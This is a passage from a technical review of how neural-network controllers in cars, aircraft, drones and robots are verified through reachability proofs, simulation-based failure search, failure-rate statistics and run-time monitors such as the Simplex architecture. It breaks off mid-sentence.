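| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | refuted, 0.03 s | proved, 4.1 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | unresolved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | unresolved |
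| Cart-pole | proved for a smaller initial set, 227 s | unresolved | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unresolved | – | – | unresolved |

Cruise control is the clearest success. A car follows another at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind, when the leader starts to brake. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the follower's acceleration ten times a second. The tools proved that for the next 5 seconds the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds. This result describes the car's behaviour in terms a driver could understand, and it covers every starting position and speed in the given ranges. But the speeds vary by only 0.2 metres per second, and the leader brakes at about 2 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of an emergency stop. The proof also assumes that the network receives the gap and the speeds as exact numbers.

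The quadrotor, a four-rotor drone with 12 state variables, has to climb to a set altitude and stay there. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the initial range of each of six variables to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the initial set's original volume.

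The cart-pole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, updates 50 times a second. The requirement covers 10 seconds, so the tool must compute 500 updates, and the excess can grow at each one. CORA proved the property after each of the four initial ranges was cut to 40% of its length, which left less than 3% of the original volume. In the docking problem, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations looked safe, but CORA's computed set grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The thin margin probably matters too, because in one corner of the initial set the spacecraft starts at 0.396 metres per second when the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property after the range of initial velocities was halved, which leaves a much wider margin.

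The verdicts on the single pendulum differ because the tools analyzed different models of it. The requirement is that the pendulum's angle stays between 0 and 1 radian from half a second to one second after the start. Three tools modeled a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies. immrax can only handle a controller that responds continuously, and in that version a run from one corner of the initial set reaches the required range too late. Akinwande and colleagues tested a third version, in which the pendulum itself moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, and found that the requirement fails there as well. The verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern three slightly different systems, but an engineer who read only "proved" or "refuted" could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a real pendulum.

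Assumptions about people can matter just as much. In a benchmark on avoiding collisions by climbing or descending, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved one encounter safe if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the same encounter ends in a near-collision if the pilot always picks the worst one.

As with image classifiers, robust training makes controllers easier to verify. For the navigation benchmark, the developers trained one controller in the ordinary way and another on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. JuliaReach could not verify the ordinary controller but verified the robust one in under 8 seconds. But scale remains a problem. None of the benchmark networks has more than 1,000 neurons, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although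 JuliaReach has become much faster.

### Replacing the camera with a network

All these controllers receive measurements such as speed and distance. A network that brakes for pedestrians receives an image, so reachability analysis also has to cover the step from the state of the world to the image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that no equation describes this step for complex scenes. When a car is 30 metres from an obstacle, the pixels still depend on the light, the road surface and everything else in view.

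Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 runway images from a flight simulator, each labelled with the aircraft's position and heading. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that another network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from the training images. Their generator takes as input the position, the heading and two extra numbers that account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

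They then attached the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of one for every pixel, so the methods for ordinary controllers apply. They divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, it also settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

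This guarantee covers every image the generator can produce, but no others. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists further simplifications: the controller received grey images of 8 by 16 pixels instead of the original colour images of 200 by 360, and a smaller network imitated the original generator to make the proof easier. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers because the generator produced odd-looking images near the ends of the full range.

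To see how much the generator misses, the researchers searched for the closest image it could produce to each training image. Most were close, and even the worst match differed mainly in the angle of the runway's edge line. This check is sensible, but it uses the images the generator learned from, so it gives little information about other stretches of runway or other weather. A close match also doesn't prove safety, because a small change to an image can flip a network's answer.

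Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since applied the same kind of analysis to emergency braking. They considered a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with 32-by-32-pixel images from a driving simulator, and divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided for a GAN that produces grey images. Their method decided all of them, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about 43 days on one GPU. In some of the failures, the car may start too close and too fast for any controller to stop it in time.

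This result is complete, but it applies to a GAN that imitates the camera poorly. The grey GAN reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses much of its structure, scoring 0.449 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a much smaller generator that scored 0.823. Its extra inputs stand for physical quantities such as the lighting, so an engineer can state which conditions a proof covers, which is hard with a GAN's arbitrary numbers. After 550 GPU-hours, the method had decided over 80% of the cells, and nearly all the rest were still waiting for analysis.

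But the proof covers a simpler vision network than the benchmark's own, which uses attention. The benchmark's network estimates distance with an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the simpler one. In about 10 GPU-hours, however, the method could verify only 10 cells for the benchmark's network, compared with 120 for the simpler one. A carmaker would have to choose between the more accurate network and the one it can verify. The images also come from a simulator, and there is no formal guarantee that either generator's output matches what a real camera would produce.

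*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates how much each pixel can change when objects in the scene move, then passes those bounds through the controller and the plant. This avoids training a generator and covers changes in geometry, but rain or glare would need a separate model.

### Assuming a limit on the network's errors

Engineers can also leave the images out of the proof and state how accurate the vision network has to be. This requirement is one half of a contract, which states what a component assumes and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. In the taxiing example, the assumption might be that the network's estimate of p is always within half a metre of the true value. An error of that size changes the steering angle by at most 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.37 degrees, so a tool can widen the range of steering angles by 0.37 degrees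 each way and continue as before. The proof then holds for any vision network that meets the contract, however large, and for any weather.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive the assumption automatically, again for a taxiing aircraft. They model the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states with transitions between them. First they check that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if perception is perfect, which exposes any faults in the controller itself. Then they allow the network to give any estimate, find the sequences that lead off the taxiway, and work backwards to rule out every estimate that makes leaving unavoidable.

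The result is the weakest assumption about the network that is sufficient to keep the modelled aircraft safe, so any network that violates it can cause a failure. It is less strict than a fixed error limit because it allows a large error where the aircraft has time to recover. It also gives developers a precise requirement for a component that usually has none.

The proof does not establish that the real network satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal check infeasible because it would have to cover the network, the camera and every outside condition. They instead propose checking the network's outputs while the aircraft is moving. The true position is usually unknown then, so the check may have to rely on the estimates alone and has to be stricter to remain safe.

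A network that is wrong on one image in a thousand breaks any contract that must always hold, even if a single error does no harm. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the fixed limit with a statistical summary. It uses data to build a model in which each perception error has a range of possible probabilities, and a probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely the whole system is to meet its requirement. A separate validation step measures how well the modelling assumptions hold, so a mismatch may show up before anyone relies on the result.

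The calculated probability depends heavily on whether the summary treats consecutive errors as independent. If a network misses an obstacle in one frame out of 100 and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. On a real road, glare that hides a pedestrian in one frame will usually still be there in the next, so ten misses in a row could be almost as common as one.

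## The case for simulation: searching for failures and estimating their rate

Proofs about camera-based controllers replace the camera with a generator, shrink the vision network or assume a limit on its errors. Simulation needs none of these steps. The simulator draws what the camera would see, the unmodified network processes the image, the controller steers or brakes, and a physics engine moves the vehicle. A testing tool only has to set up the scene and record what happens, so it can treat everything in between as a black box. It can therefore test a network with 300 neurons or a billion, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

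*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a simulated valet-parking system at DENSO, a car-parts supplier. The simulation runs a learned object detector, a path planner, an emergency brake, a learned component that follows the planned path, and a model of the car's dynamics. Engineers can therefore check directly whether the moving car ever hits a pedestrian, even if they don't know how accurate the detector has to be.

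Esen and Liao also repeat a common argument against relying on road tests, which is that a highly automated car would have to drive an estimated minimum of 6.62 billion kilometres to demonstrate its safety. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take about 150 years to cover that distance. Simulated cars can drive in parallel on rented computers, and the simulator can record each crash. An engineer can then replay the crash with the other car two metres further back, for example, to see whether it still happens.

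Engineers use simulation to find failures and to estimate how often a system would fail in ordinary use. The search for failures, called falsification, is an automated search for a run that violates the specification. A falsification tool can put the worst weather and the most aggressive drivers into every run, so the share of its runs that fail does not indicate the failure rate on the road. To estimate that rate, engineers have to simulate situations in their real-world proportions or correct for the difference.

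### Scoring how close a run came to failing

Most falsification tools work from a score that measures how close a run came to breaking a rule. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and a program computes the rule's robustness for each run. Take the rule that the distance to the car ahead is always above 5 metres. The program subtracts 5 from the distance at every moment and keeps the lowest result:

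| Run | Distance at successive seconds (m) | Robustness | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 14, 9, 8, 12 | 8 − 5 = 3 | obeyed |
| B | 20, 13, 7, 5.4, 9 | 5.4 − 5 = 0.4 | obeyed |
| C | 20, 12, 6, 4.2, 7 | 4.2 − 5 = −0.8 | broken |

A plain pass or fail would not distinguish run A from run B. With the scores, a search can start from B and try small variations, one of which may be run C. The score is also a margin. Under the definition in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018), any run whose distances stay within 0.4 metres of run B's also obeys the rule.

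Longer rules combine these scores. "Always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest, while "and" takes the lower of two scores and "or" the higher. This can cause trouble when the units differ. If the rule also limits the speed to 15 metres per second, and the car in run B peaks at 12, the program compares a speed margin of 3 metres per second with the margin of 0.4 metres and reports the smaller number. Unless engineers rescale the quantities, the search may neglect half of the rule.

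The failure with the lowest score is not always the most useful one either. If a pedestrian steps out two metres in front of a fast car, the score is very low, but no controller could have stopped in time. Tuncali and colleagues therefore look for cases with scores near zero, such as a collision at very low speed, which a slightly better system might have avoided.

### A full loop on a runway

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that builds a complete process around this score. Users describe scenes in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language. A few lines of Scenic can place one car at a random point on a lane's centre line and another between 5 and 8 metres behind it, and each run of the program produces a different scene that fits the description. The driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) builds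 on Scenic, and a newer framework, ScenicProver, combines Scenic simulations with proofs.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied the toolkit to TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. Its neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from the images of a camera on the wing, and a handwritten controller then steers. One pass through the loop goes like this:

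1. Write the scenario. The Scenic program picks a time between 6 am and 6 pm. Two thirds of the scenes are dry, with any of six cloud types. In the rest, rain falls at 25% to 100% of full strength from suitable clouds. The aircraft starts up to 2,000 metres down the runway, up to 8 metres off the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course.
2. Sample it. This gives one concrete scene, such as light rain at 8.10 am with the aircraft 3 metres to the left.
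3. Simulate. The flight simulator X-Plane draws the camera images while TaxiNet steers for 30 seconds.
4. Score the run. The rule is that within 10 seconds the aircraft comes within 1.5 metres of the centre line and then stays there. An aircraft that settles on the line and later drifts 1.2 metres away scores 0.3.
5. Choose the next sample, either at random or by using the earlier scores to move towards failures.
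6. Use the failures. VerifAI lists them in a table, engineers look for patterns, and a Scenic program generates new images for retraining the network.

TaxiNet failed so often that random sampling was enough to find failures. It satisfied the rule in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of them.

Fremont and colleagues also used the table of results to help explain the failures. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off about 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. Its performance was erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, so they switched off shadows in the simulator, and the fluctuations stopped. They then gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. Every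 failing case they repeated now passed, so the fault lay in the network and not in the controller. Nobody can run the shadow experiment at a real airport, and a solver's counterexample made of altered pixels would not have led them to try it.

They retrained the network on new images generated by the Scenic program, using as many images as in the original training set. The new network obeyed the rule in 82% of runs. Another version, trained on scenes that covered the range of conditions more evenly than random ones, reached 83% and left the runway in 0.6% of runs. It still failed at the crossing, so the next training set contained more starts between 1,200 and 1,600 metres. The improvement is large, but about one run in six still broke the rule. The test was also favourable because the training and test scenes came from the same program and simulator.

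### Searching when failures are rare

Random sampling needs no tuning and tends to find varied failures, but once a system is fairly reliable, nearly every run finds nothing. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores to choose each run. After each run, it updates a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried scene and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs a scene where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high. This suits slow simulators and scenes with a handful of parameters.

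Dreossi and colleagues used the scores to search for failures and found one that few testers would have thought of. A simulated car had to change lanes when it came within 15 metres of some traffic cones. The search could vary the positions of the objects and the colour of a broken-down car behind the cones. When that car was orange, the network detected it instead of the cones, so the test car changed lanes too early and crashed. However, such searches tend to return many similar failures.

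Bayesian optimisation works poorly when something can go wrong at every time step, because a run then has hundreds of parameters. Adaptive stress testing (AST) was designed for this case, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* cites aircraft collision avoidance as one of AST's first uses.

 

The method searches for the most probable way for the system to fail. It trains an adversary, a second program that adds a disturbance at every step, such as an error in the measured position of another car. The adversary learns from a numerical reward, losing points if a run ends without a collision, and more points the further apart the cars stayed. It also loses points for improbable disturbances. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the penalty for an error of z standard deviations is z²/2 points. The adversary would lose 5 points in total for ten errors of one standard deviation and 9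 for two errors of three standard deviations, so training favours the ten small errors, which are about 55 times as likely. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same approach to collisions between ships.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried AST on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The planner chooses paths with a hierarchy of rules and numerical optimisation, so the study tested the search methods more than a learned component. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the AST adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. Warner and colleagues also tested a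 method that repeatedly trains a diffusion model, a type of generator common in image tools, on the most dangerous noise found so far. This method caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

AST found far more failures, but they resembled one another and relied on much less probable noise. These differences are partly due to the adversary's settings, since in trials with a smaller penalty for runs without a collision, it caused fewer collisions but used more probable noise. The nine collisions from the diffusion model may be more useful to an engineer. In four of them, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

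A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, just as a failed attack on an image classifier is weak evidence that the classifier is robust. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that neither stress testing nor rate estimation guarantees performance, because both can miss scenarios.

### Measuring where behaviour changes

A single failure doesn't show how far a problem extends. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) varied one measured factor at a time to find the value at which a system's behaviour changes. They tested six learned driving systems and one rule-based program in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

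In one set of scenarios, two parked cars leave a gap that shrinks from 3.64 metres to nothing in 12 steps, and each system was tested three times at each width. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, and Bulat and colleagues count any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked. TFv6, one of the learned systems, usually attempted gaps wider than about 2.8 metres and stopped in all 12 runs where the gap counted as blocked. BridgeDrive and SimLingo never stopped, even when the parked cars closed the road completely. BridgeDrive pushed one of the parked cars as far as 55 metres.

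CARLA's usual driving score hid this difference. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions, so a car can score higher by forcing its way through than by stopping. SimLingo averaged 52.2 on the blocked gaps, while the systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Using this score to guide a search would have directed it away from some of the worst behaviour.

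Good behaviour in one setting did not carry over to another. In left turns across oncoming traffic, TFv6 waited in only 6 of the 29 cases where the gap was too short, and four of the other learned systems never waited. SimLingo needed the widest gap of any system to pass the parked cars cleanly (3.38 metres), but the narrowest to pass between a vending machine and some street barriers (2.44 metres). An engineer who tested only one kind of obstacle would have ranked the systems wrongly for the other.

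### From runs to a failure rate

Suppose a system fails in a share p of all runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that N runs all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. So 10,000 runs without a failure support a claim that the rate is below about 0.0003. A claim that the rate is below one in a million needs about three million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one run fails.

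Warner and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.0% for the truck planner under random noise, but by this bound, 2,000 runs without a collision are compatible with a rate of up to one collision in every 670 cut-ins. TFv6 stopped 12 times out of 12, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 22% (calculated with the exact formula, which matters when N is this small).

A target of one collision per million cut-ins is reasonable, because 10,000 trucks that each meet ten cut-ins a day would still have a collision every ten days on average. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), raising the driving policy's failure rate from one in a million to one in 100,000 increased the probability of a minor accident over 9,100 hours from about 0.1% to 1.2%. Demonstrating the lower rate may be very difficult, according to the same study.

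Computing power is not necessarily the obstacle. Warner and colleagues needed about 26 hours for 2,000 runs on a rented machine that costs $1.20 an hour. At that speed, three million runs would take about 39,000 machine-hours and cost around $47,000, and a thousand machines could finish them in two days. But the result would apply only to one manoeuvre and one version of the software, under an assumed distribution of noise, and the runs would not show how well the simulator matches real driving.

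The runs also have to be independent samples of the conditions in use. If the simulator and the system are both deterministic, running one scene a thousand times gives no more information than running it once. In CARLA, by contrast, Bulat and colleagues ran the same scene five times with the same random seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. They therefore treat each run as one draw from a range of possible outcomes.

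When some runs fail, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a planner that takes sampled failures into account had a failure rate of 0.846 in 10,000 over 130,000 simulations. That is only 11 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4 to 1.5 in 10,000. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives similar arithmetic for a walking robot that fails in 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. An estimate accurate to 10% requires roughly a hundred failures, and it takes about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

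Importance sampling can reduce these numbers. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weight each run by its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation. Suppose glare affects one encounter in 1,000, but engineers put it into half of 10,000 simulated runs. Each run with glare has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. If 50 of the 5,000 runs with glare fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 1/500 ÷ 10,000, or one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would probably have produced no failures in 10,000 runs.

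But applying the 3/N rule to the other 5,000 runs shows that the failure rate without glare could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, which is 60 times the overall estimate. Importance sampling needs few runs when engineers already know where the failures are, but otherwise it can badly understate the failure rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses this by combining importance sampling with adaptive exploration, which looks for critical regions that ordinary sampling would rarely reach.

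### What it means to cover the scenarios

Someone still has to choose the scenarios. VIVAS, a framework funded by the European Space Agency, automates part of that choice. Its developers built it for space robots, using a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of a robot whose AI predicted its resource use and looked for unplanned scientific opportunities. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, later connected it to CARLA and tested four learned driving systems.

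VIVAS relies on a model checker, a program that searches a simplified model for behaviour that breaks a rule. Goyal and colleagues give it a rule such as "the two other cars never box in the test car", and the counterexample is then a recipe for producing exactly that situation. Their model has three lanes, one-second time steps and two other cars, whose positions it records on a three-by-three grid around the test car. A scenario is a change from one arrangement on the grid to another. There are 4,096 such scenarios, and the researchers selected 144. VIVAS turned each into 12 concrete runs, with four kinds of weather and three starting positions, which made 1,728 runs for each driving system:

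| Driving system | Runs with a frontal crash | Runs that missed the destination | Runs in which the planned scenario occurred | Scenarios that occurred at least once (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 816 | 90 |
| TF++ | 228 | 230 | 610 | 86 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 | 35 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 | 64 |

TCP's low number of crashes is misleading, because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane and usually didn't reach its destination. The rule against crashing should be paired with one that requires the car to complete its route.

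The right-hand columns show how far a plan can differ from what happens in the simulator. The model checker produced all 144 scenarios, so coverage of the abstract model was complete, but in CARLA no driving system encountered more than 90 of them. The test cars' speeds varied more than the model assumed, and CARLA's cars braked at up to 15 metres per second squared, although the model allowed only 4.6. VIVAS counts a planned situation towards coverage only if the recording shows that it occurred. Without that check, reported coverage could have been 100%. The runs that did not follow the plan were still useful, since they included 172 of Interfuser's 253 crashes.

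Software testers also measure coverage of discrete settings by the combinations of values their tests include. Ten settings with four values each have over a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of values for any two settings. Tuncali and colleagues use lists of such runs, called covering arrays, and cite evidence that testing combinations of two to four inputs finds more than 90% of software failures. That evidence concerns software in general, and there is little reason to expect the same figure for a neural network, whose errors may depend on many small details of an image.

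Scenario coverage therefore records which kinds of situation the engineers tried. It can expose a gap, such as a test plan with no night driving, but it does not show that the system handles every case within a category. In one VIVAS scenario, Interfuser crashed into a car that cut in from the right on a rainy night, but did not crash in the other three kinds of weather. One successful run of TaxiNet could have covered "clear afternoon", even though TaxiNet's performance rose and fell as the shadow crossed the picture. Coverage also doesn't account for how often each situation occurs, so it cannot replace an estimate of the failure rate.

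The list of categories can also be incomplete. The VIVAS highway has no pedestrians and no third car in traffic, and the driving systems never exceed 18 km/h. Rain obscures the camera's view but, because of how CARLA works, does not make the road slippery.

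## The case for run-time monitoring: watching a component that cannot be proved safe

Unlike a proof or a simulation, a run-time monitor checks the system in the conditions it actually meets, including those nobody thought of. Supporters of monitoring prove a small monitor, a switch and a fallback instead of the large vision network, so that the whole system stays safe even when the network is wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than making it fully verifiable. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, similarly advises using few components that are hard to analyse and designing the system so that their failures cannot spread.

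The case for run-time monitoring is strong because checking that a car is safe is usually easier than driving it. A network that steers has to produce a good command for every image, while the monitor only has to detect when the car is getting too close to an obstacle, which may take one formula and a distance sensor.

Monitoring could also let the maker retrain a network without repeating the safety argument, as long as that argument never relied on the network's weights. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this "separation", but argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks it. That could happen if, for example, engineers relied on a measurement that the monitor catches 95% of the current network's bad commands. A retrained network may make different mistakes, so they would have to measure again. A guarantee still holds after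 retraining only if it covers every command a network could give.

### Switching while the fallback can still recover

Most designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It has a high-performance but untrusted controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one to use.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake at 6 metres per second squared. If 0.4 seconds pass before the brakes take effect, the car needs a distance of

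d = vt + v²/(2a) = 5.6 + 16.1,

or about 22 metres. If the engineers forgot the delay and set the threshold at 16 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at nearly 30 km/h. On a wet road where the car brakes half as hard, it needs about 38 metres. A monitor that cannot measure the road's grip has to assume the worst, so on a dry road it will brake 16 metres earlier than necessary. The same formula also gives a speed limit. If the sensor can only be relied on within 38 metres, the car must not exceed 50 km/h in the wet.

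For other machines, the point beyond which a safe controller can no longer recover is harder to find. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to balance a real pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Their monitor uses the angles and speeds to compute a number that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of a region from which the safe controller should always recover. The safe controller takes over at 1 and hands back control below 0.1, which keeps the two controllers from constantly swapping. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose control and the safe controller brought the pendulum back into balance.

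Strictly speaking, the monitor should check the predicted next state, because a single bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues omitted this prediction to save computing time. They reasoned that their region was much smaller than the true one, and the problem never occurred in their tests. That is probably fine for a pendulum on a bench, but it means the safety argument rests partly on test results instead of proof.

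A safe region that is too small is also a problem, because the network can work freely only inside it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the region for mobile robots by switching between several fallback controllers. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to prove the fallback safe in advance. Before the system follows a new command, it checks that a safe backup plan would still exist afterwards. If the check fails, the system carries out the last plan that passed. This means that even the fallback can be a neural network. In one case study, this design provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

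A shield intervenes more gently. Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They work out in advance which actions in each state could lead to danger, and the shield replaces only those actions, leaving the program otherwise in control. Safety filters are similar but adjust a continuous command, such as a steering angle, as little as possible. Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can introduce chattering, or rapid switching back and forth.

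*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025. Its eight categories include shields and run-time verification. Among the gaps it identifies across the field is limited real-world validation.

### From a written rule to a working monitor

Engineers can write a monitor by hand, but they can also generate one from a rule in temporal logic. Take the rule that a pedestrian alert must never stay on for four readings in a row without braking. The generated program needs only a counter. At each reading it adds one if the alert is on and the brakes are off, and otherwise resets to zero:

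| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | off | on | on | on | on |
| Brakes | off | off | off | off | off |
| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4: alarm |

Several tools automate this translation. R2U2, which appears in Agogino's slides, combines temporal rules with statistical reasoning. ROSMonitoring places monitors between a robot's programs, where they can check messages and block those that break a rule. Copilot, which NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers, turns rules about streams of sensor readings into C code. It accepts only rules that depend on a limited number of past readings, so the monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory.

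A generated monitor is only useful if the generator translated the rule correctly. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built CopilotVerifier to prove this for each monitor. Their example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18°C and turns it off above 21°C. In the rule, the temperatures form an endless stream. In the C code, they occupy five slots in memory, and each new reading overwrites the oldest. The proof has three parts:

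1. At the start, the five slots hold the same values as the stream.
2. If they match at any moment, they still match after one more reading.
3. At every reading, the rule and the code trigger the same actions with the same values.

The first two parts together show that the code and the rule match for as long as the monitor runs, a relation called a bisimulation. For the thermostat, a solver has to prove five small statements about the start and 44 about a single step. Thirty of the 44 are checks that the code never reads or writes outside its five slots.

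The verifier exposed several bugs in Copilot itself. For example, the C code for a function that computes the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of 0. Scott and colleagues also verified monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

The proof doesn't show that 18°C is the right threshold. It also covers only code compiled without optimisation, while engineers may deploy an optimised version, so they still have to trust the compiler and the verifier's model of C. For decimal arithmetic, the verifier by default shows only that the code performs the same operations in the same order as the rule, which does not cover rounding errors. This is still a much stronger result than anyone has for a large vision network, and Scott and colleagues built the verifier in just under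 a year.

### Tests with a faulty network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a Collins Aerospace demonstration on a taxiing task like TaxiNet's. Three monitors separately estimated the distance from the centre line, one using GPS, one using conventional image processing to detect the painted line, and one adding up the aircraft's accelerations. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. Another component predicted where the aircraft would be if it stopped, and slowed or halted it if that point was too far from the line. The engineers generated this component and the selector from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

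They then deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These were individual runs, so they show that the design can work but not how often it fails.

One objection is that if GPS is accurate enough to check the network, it could steer the aircraft instead. Part of the answer is that a monitor can tolerate larger errors than a controller, because it only has to keep the aircraft on the runway. But the monitors are weakest when the network is most needed. Without GPS or a visible line, they have only the measured accelerations to work from, and a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 4.5 metres after 30 seconds.

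*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration that dealt with aircraft in flight. A neural planner and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around an intruder, and the monitoring software predicts where both routes lead before choosing one. The engineers again tested it with an intentionally defective network. In a separate analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, the solver Marabou found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which is the kind of fault such a monitor is meant to catch.

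*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for cars that detects obstacles with lidar (laser distance measurement) and a geometric algorithm instead of a neural network. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The guarantee therefore covers low obstacles only when they are close, which limits the car's safe speed.

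They tested the monitor in CARLA with TransFuser++, the learned system that appears as TF++ in the VIVAS results. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands that the network had given on an empty road. Each setup had ten runs:

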